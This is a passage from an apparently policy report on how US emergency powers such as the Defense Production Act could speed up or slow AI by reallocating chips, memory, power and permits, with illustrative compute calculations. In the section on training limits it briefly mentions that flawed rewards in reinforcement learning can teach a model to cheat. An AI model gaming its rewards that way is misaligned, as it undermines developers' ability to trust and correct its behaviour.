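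Taiwan also has a mobilization law that lets the government requisition property in wartime, but it would have more urgent uses for that power than allocating AI chips. A war over Taiwan could stop TSMC's factories, and no emergency law could replace their output.

Washington would therefore have to persuade these governments to use their powers for American buyers. In 2021, Taiwan responded to foreign appeals by talking to its chipmakers but did not issue an order. American officials have since taken a harder line. In January 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told memory makers that they could build factories in the United States or pay a 100 percent tariff. But a tariff on memory would raise the cost of American data centers, and a new factory would take years to relieve a shortage.

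### The memory shortage of 2026

AI has caused the current memory shortage in two ways. Data centers buy a lot of memory, and high-bandwidth memory takes up a disproportionate share of factory capacity. Micron has estimated that high-bandwidth memory needs about three times as much silicon as ordinary memory to hold the same amount of data.

Suppose a factory makes 100 units of ordinary memory a month and switches 30 percent of its wafers to high-bandwidth memory. It now makes 70 units of ordinary memory and 10 units of high-bandwidth memory. Total output falls by a fifth even though the factory processes as many wafers as before.

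Large AI companies have also reserved supplies far in advance. In October 2025, OpenAI announced preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 memory wafers a month. These were only plans, but no carmaker or hospital supplier could place an order of that size.

Consumers were among the first to lose out. In December 2025, Micron said it would stop selling memory under its Crucial brand, popular with people who build their own computers, to free supplies for larger customers. Carmakers, medical device makers and telecommunications companies have since warned of higher prices and shortages. The European Commission expects AI's demand for memory to keep growing and to further strain already fragile supply chains.

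It also cites a forecast that world chip sales would pass $1 trillion in 2026, up from $700.9 billion in 2025. That increase of more than 40 percent includes AI processors and higher prices, so it does not measure the memory shortage. A shortage can raise the value of sales while many buyers get fewer chips.

No government appears to have ordered memory makers to change which customers they serve. In the United States, the chip industry opposed the coalition that asked for urgent action in June. The EU has no large memory factory to direct, and higher prices alone would not meet its test for a crisis as long as critical sectors could still buy what they needed. South Korea has the factories, but its largest companies are profiting from the high prices.

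The 2021 argument against priority ratings is weaker in the 2026 memory shortage. Moving carmakers up the queue in 2021 might have taken chips from hospitals, whereas in 2026 the customer who had to wait would often be a cloud company or an AI developer. Cars and medical devices use a small share of the world's memory, so a government could protect their supply of ordinary memory with little effect on AI.

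## How much these powers could speed up or slow down AI

Giving carmakers priority for memory would barely affect AI, but a government could use emergency powers to change the pace of AI on purpose. It could move existing chips to a favored developer, pay for factories that add to the supply, or remove a delay that keeps a data center from opening. Moving chips works fastest, but it takes those chips from other customers.

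The times in this table come from past uses of each power where there are any, and are otherwise rough estimates.

| Power | Input affected | Time to first effect | Does total supply grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority rating | Chips, servers, transformers, turbines | Weeks to months, if the supplier has stock or already makes the item | No |
| Allocation | The same goods, and perhaps computing time | Weeks to months | No |
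| Title III aid | Grid equipment, circuit boards, chip materials | 2 to 17 months to the first award, then one to three years to expand or build a plant | Yes |
| DPA order to run an energy facility | Fuel, and perhaps electricity | One day for an idle pipeline, years for a new power plant | Yes, if courts uphold the order |
| Section 202(c) order | Electricity from existing plants | Days | No, but it can prevent a loss |
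| Faster federal permits | Sites and power plants | Months, or no effect where a site needs no federal permit | It arrives sooner |
| Requisition | Data centers and factories | Days to take possession, perhaps months to use the site well | No |
| Voluntary agreement | Compute that developers share | About six months during the pandemic | No |

Congress wrote Title III to increase production, but it is the slowest of these powers for anything that needs a new factory. The other powers mostly change who gets something or when they get it.

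### What leading developers lack

Priority is most valuable to a buyer who cannot pay to be served first, and leading AI developers usually can. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that the top developers do not use most of the world's AI compute. Anthropic and OpenAI have had enough revenue and funding to increase their compute faster than the world total has grown.

Much of the rest of the compute belongs to the companies that rent it to AI developers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A government that took chips from Amazon to help one developer might therefore take them from Anthropic, which uses one of Amazon's largest sites.

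This could change within a few years. If the top developers come to hold most of the world's compute, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on chip production. Moving other companies' chips to a leading developer would then achieve less, because those companies would have fewer to give up, and adding supply would matter more.

Chips are also only part of what makes models better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer measured how the company's models had improved since 2023. Kaplan (2026) wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 in 2025.

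Compute still matters, and Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to a Chinese account of the statement, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards. A developer with twice the chips might run twice as many experiments and still train a final model of the same size.

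Researchers disagree about how much those experiments matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Tadepalli replied in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute to test their ideas. Counting that compute separately cuts AI's share of the speed-up from 80 percent to less than half. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

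Money is less effective at securing electricity. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, calculates that power is about 5 percent of the cost of owning an AI data center, so paying double for it would raise a developer's total costs by only about 5 percent. But a high bid does not increase a turbine factory's capacity, and IFP noted in early 2025 that GE Vernova had reportedly sold out of gas turbines beyond 2030. A developer can try to buy another customer's place in the queue, but if nobody will sell, a priority rating can still move its order ahead.

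Electrical transformers are a similar case. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, from the Coalition for Prosperous America, reports waits of up to five years for large ones and delays facing about 40 percent of planned US data center capacity. The coalition campaigns to protect American manufacturers, so it has reason to stress dependence on imports, but the long waits are well known.

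Other delays are political, and a priority rating on a transformer order does not help a developer whose project the state has paused. Local opposition helped to block or stall 48 data center projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to *AI First* (2026), a paper from the Climate and Community Institute, which supports such campaigns. In the summer of 2026, New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers. Pennsylvania's governor removed data centers from the state's fast-track permitting program and told developers to commit to paying for the infrastructure they need. Sofi (2026) argues in *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* that the dispute over who pays if the expected demand never arrives has itself become a constraint.

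Some of the demand for power is also speculative. Developers had asked American Electric Power's Ohio utility for more than 30,000 megawatts before it introduced a special data center tariff. When the utility made them pay for studies, a step that required no emergency powers, about 13,000 megawatts remained, and developers eventually signed new contracts for 5,642. Officials who assigned priority ratings based on the original requests would have rated many projects that were never going to be built.

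In a 2025 paper, the AI developer Anthropic asked for faster permits for transmission lines, loans to expand production of grid parts and turbines, and reserves of that equipment. These measures would add supply or remove delay, but they would not move chips from one company to another.

### An illustrative calculation: doubling one developer's compute

Suppose the government did it anyway and doubled one developer's compute with chips from other companies. No published study appears to estimate what that would gain under the DPA, but a simple formula gives a rough idea:

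head start in years = ln(k) / ln(G)

Here k is the factor by which the developer's compute rises, G is the factor by which its effective compute normally grows in a year, and ln is the natural logarithm. Effective compute combines chips and algorithms. Epoch AI describes software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed for the same capability, so an algorithm that halves the compute needed has the same effect as doubling the chips.

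The result depends heavily on G. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gains from better algorithms at about sixfold a year. Multiplying the two gives a G of about 30. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports slower growth, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter.

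| Assumed yearly growth | Compute doubles | Compute rises 2.5-fold, as in *AI 2027* | Compute rises 4.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales only (G = 2.5) | 9.1 months | 12.0 months | 19.7 months |
| Training compute only (G = 5) | 5.2 months | 6.8 months | 11.2 months |
| Chip sales and algorithms (G = 15) | 3.1 months | 4.1 months | 6.7 months |
| Training compute and algorithms (G = 30) | 2.4 months | 3.2 months | 5.3 months |

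The gain is small because compute grows fast without help. A developer whose compute grows fivefold a year would have doubled it in about five months anyway. Kaplan's account of the importance of algorithms supports the lower two rows, so a doubling probably saves two to three months. One reading of METR's finding is that effective compute now grows at twice the pace that G = 30 implies, which would reduce the gain to about five weeks.

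Extra compute also helps researchers find better algorithms, so the gain continues beyond the single jump in the formula. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same staff, doubling research compute makes software progress about 37 percent faster (2^0.45 ≈ 1.37). At G = 30, that would add about 2.3 months to the developer's lead for every year it kept the extra chips, so after one year the continuing gain would be about as large as the original jump.

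Some algorithms also work much better in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A developer that received a lot of compute at once might therefore gain more than the formula suggests. But doubling compute is a much smaller increase than the one in the example, so this effect is probably modest here.

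Transferring chips also slows the company that loses them. Suppose the favored developer has 100,000 chips and gets another 100,000 from a rival that had 150,000. The rival keeps a third of its compute. At G = 5, the rival falls back 8.2 months while the favored developer moves forward 5.2, and in Greenblatt's model the rival's software progress slows by 39 percent. The favored developer gains more than a year on its rival, but the government has sped up the most advanced models by much less. If the rival would have made the next important discovery, the transfer might slow AI as a whole.

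### The estimate of a two-year acceleration

The largest published estimate is for a full national project, not the DPA alone. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) considered a US government project that combined the private sector's AI compute and invested as large a share of the economy as the Apollo program did at its peak, about $244 billion a year. They estimated that the project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the trend.

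Combining the compute under one organization would account for about a year of that, even without the extra money. Berg and Ho estimate that it would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. The table gives a similar result, 11.2 months for a 4.5-fold increase at G = 5, because both calculations compare a one-time increase with a yearly trend.

They did not see electricity as an obstacle. The run would need the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips and 7.4 gigawatts of power, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants that companies already planned to install in 2027. They suggested that the government could use the DPA to prioritize orders for the equipment and could also requisition power from nearby plants.

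That last step has no basis in the current Act, because Title II lapsed in 1953. The estimate as a whole also lacks a clear legal basis, since half of the acceleration comes from consolidation and the DPA gives the President no clear power to merge companies' data centers. Giving priority to turbines would be lawful, but would not produce the estimated two years by itself.

Events since July 2025 have weakened the other half. The $244 billion a year was meant to represent an extraordinary national effort, but the Carnegie Endowment estimated that the biggest American technology companies would spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026. Private investors have supplied the money without a national project. If Anthropic can advance the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, a training run 2,000 times larger is a poor measure of how far ahead a country would be.

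Berg and Ho also caution that a war over Taiwan could create the political will for a national project while cutting off the chips it would need. They add that very large training runs require smaller experiments first, which money cannot easily speed up. Their estimate is best read as an upper limit on how much consolidation and unlimited political support could increase compute, with the DPA contributing a small part.

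### An illustrative calculation: opening a gigawatt site a year early

Unlike moving chips, removing a delay takes compute from nobody if the chips would otherwise have sat idle for lack of power. Suppose an emergency power lets a one-gigawatt data center open in January 2026 instead of January 2027. How much would that add to the compute the United States gained in 2026?

No exact count of new US capacity exists, but two rough methods give similar estimates. One starts with the world's AI data centers, which had about 30 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and chips become 40 percent more energy efficient, as Berg and Ho assume, power grows by a factor of about 1.79 (2.5 / 1.4). The other starts with spending. Epoch AI says AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year and estimates the cost of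 the 1.1-gigawatt Anthropic-Amazon site in Indiana at $35 billion.

| | From growth in power | From spending |
|---|---|---|
| Added worldwide in a year | 23.6 gigawatts | 31.4 gigawatts |
| Added in the United States, at three-quarters of the total | 17.7 gigawatts | 23.6 gigawatts |
| One gigawatt as a share of US additions | 5.7 percent | 4.2 percent |

A single site would therefore raise the year's additions by about 4 to 6 percent. When compute grows 2.5-fold in a year, chips added that year make up 60 percent of the year-end total, so the site would raise total US compute by about 3 percent. Without the site, the country would reach the same level 10 to 13 days later.

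The owner would gain more. If a developer with two gigawatts opened a third, it would have 50 percent more compute, worth 1.4 months at G = 30 or three months at G = 5. Either way, most of the advantage would disappear a year later, when the site would have opened anyway.

Ten such sites would put the country about three to four months ahead, if enough chips were ready for them. But a priority rating on a transformer for one data center can delay another data center that ordered from the same factory. Officials would speed up AI as a whole only if the delayed customers were in other industries or other countries, or if the government removed a delay that did not involve scarce equipment, such as a slow permit.

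The Federation of American Scientists notes that Title I can put domestic orders ahead of exports. For turbines, this may be the quickest way to increase the American supply, because it needs no new factory. It would not increase the world's supply, and foreign buyers would have good reason to be angry.

### Proposals to use emergency powers for AI

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has made the most detailed case for using the DPA to build AI infrastructure. It wants the government to create "Special Compute Zones", areas where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least five gigawatts. The government would use the DPA to speed up permits and fix equipment shortages, especially of gas turbines. In return, developers would have to protect their models from theft by foreign governments.

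In *Compute in America*, a talk on the same plan, Arnab Datta of IFP suggested using the Act to prioritize turbine orders for AI data centers. The Washington Examiner's *A Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook for the US* describes Tim Fist's version, which would also prioritize transformers and small nuclear reactors.

IFP's argument about turbines is sound within limits, since developers cannot get them simply by outbidding everyone else. But a utility that loses its place in the turbine queue may also have been building a plant for data centers. The permitting part has a weaker legal basis, although the Justice Department's 2026 opinion on the Sable pipeline gives it more support than it had when IFP wrote. The security conditions are probably the part that a government could get only by offering something in return, because developers racing each other have little reason to pay for such protection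 themselves.

A House bill from November 2025 would add large AI data centers, and the power plants and transmission lines that serve them, to Title III. According to congress.wiki's summary, it would also narrow court review and give opponents 60 days to sue. That would address the uncertainty that makes lenders wait, but the bill has shown no progress since it was introduced.

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) proposed that the government use the DPA to acquire AI chips for a public cloud. Its legal argument relies on Congress's 2003 decision to add critical infrastructure to the definition of national defense, and on a commission that had counted computing equipment as such infrastructure. This shows that lawmakers were thinking about computing, though the definition covers only the "protection and restoration" of critical infrastructure. A public cloud would shift chips from commercial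 customers to researchers and agencies without increasing the total supply.

Opponents mostly do not deny that the Act could speed up construction. When the Biden administration was reportedly considering using it for data centers, a coalition of environmental, consumer and technology groups warned of a less reliable grid, higher electricity bills, more fossil fuel use and harm to nearby communities, according to Public Citizen's *Alarming Plan from White House Would Ramrod AI Data Center Construction*. Their disagreement with IFP is largely about who should bear the burdens of faster construction. Residents who think an emergency order has imposed those burdens on them may support a moratorium like the one New York adopted.

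### How the same powers could slow AI

Most rated orders have nothing to do with AI, and they take priority over AI developers' unrated orders. The war with Iran strained US reserves of munitions, including interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). Missiles mostly use older chips than AI servers do, so missile orders probably compete with AI developers more for circuit boards, power electronics and skilled manufacturers than for AI chips. Data center builders could lose production time to rated orders, as some drug companies did to rated vaccines.

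Weapons factories also need electricity. The grid region that includes northern Virginia and Ohio has 55 percent of US titanium capacity and half of US aluminum capacity, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis that Sofi cites. Companies plan to add 48.5 gigawatts of data centers there, about 30 percent of the region's peak demand in summer 2025. In a war, officials might have to choose between powering a smelter and powering a data center, and the DPA would more clearly support powering the smelter.

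Fear of government control could slow AI more than any single order. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons compute might fall below its trend. A gigawatt of capacity costs about $32 billion, so if investment would otherwise be $1 trillion in a year, a drop of just over 3 percent would remove about a gigawatt, as much as the early site gained. Investors could easily cut back by more than that if they thought the government might requisition data centers or make them serve a rival at ordinary prices.

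Nobody appears to have measured how the risk of seizure affects investment in AI. Spending has kept growing despite the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic in February 2026, but those threats concerned a contract rather than the ownership of a data center. Investors would learn much more about the risk from an actual seizure.

Lawsuits would add to the uncertainty, especially for new plants that still need financing. If a developer used an emergency order instead of an ordinary nine-month permit process, and its lenders then waited a year for an appeal to be decided, the project would be three months later than under the ordinary process.

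Other governments could respond with similar measures. China's export block during the Nexperia dispute stopped car plants within weeks, and AI is similarly vulnerable because it depends on memory from South Korea. If a dispute over American priority orders cut the memory available for US-bound AI chips by a tenth, the United States might add about two gigawatts less AI capacity in a year, a loss twice as large as its gain from the early site.

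### Using the powers to restrict training

A President could also try to slow AI by allocating chips to other uses or sponsoring a voluntary agreement among developers. It would be difficult to show that the restriction serves the national defense, as the law requires, and to choose what to restrict.

A limit on the size of training runs would be simple, but it might miss the most capable models. California and New York both use a threshold of 10^26 operations in defining which developers their AI safety laws cover. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay below that level and remain at the frontier without slowing its research.

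Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins (lower is better). Kaplan objects that loss ignores what models learn afterward. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, while o3 scored 149, so a rule based on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first. Such a rule might also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because a flaw in the rewards can teach a model to cheat.

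Research compute may be a better target. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log how they use their chips and limit the share of compute that goes to improving capabilities. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. Under Greenblatt's model, software progress would slow by about 42 percent if labor stayed the same. The slowdown could be larger in practice, because the AI systems that now do much of the research also need compute.

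An allocation order could in principle impose the same split by reserving most of a data center's capacity for defense work or other customers. Officials would then need to know what the chips were being used for. Section 705 lets them demand records, and Dean and Larsen argue that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. Without such checks, a company could continue an experiment by labeling it as work for customers.

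Developers can also slow down without an order. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. At G = 30, a transfer that doubled a developer's compute would save it about ten weeks, and a six-week delay is more than half that long.
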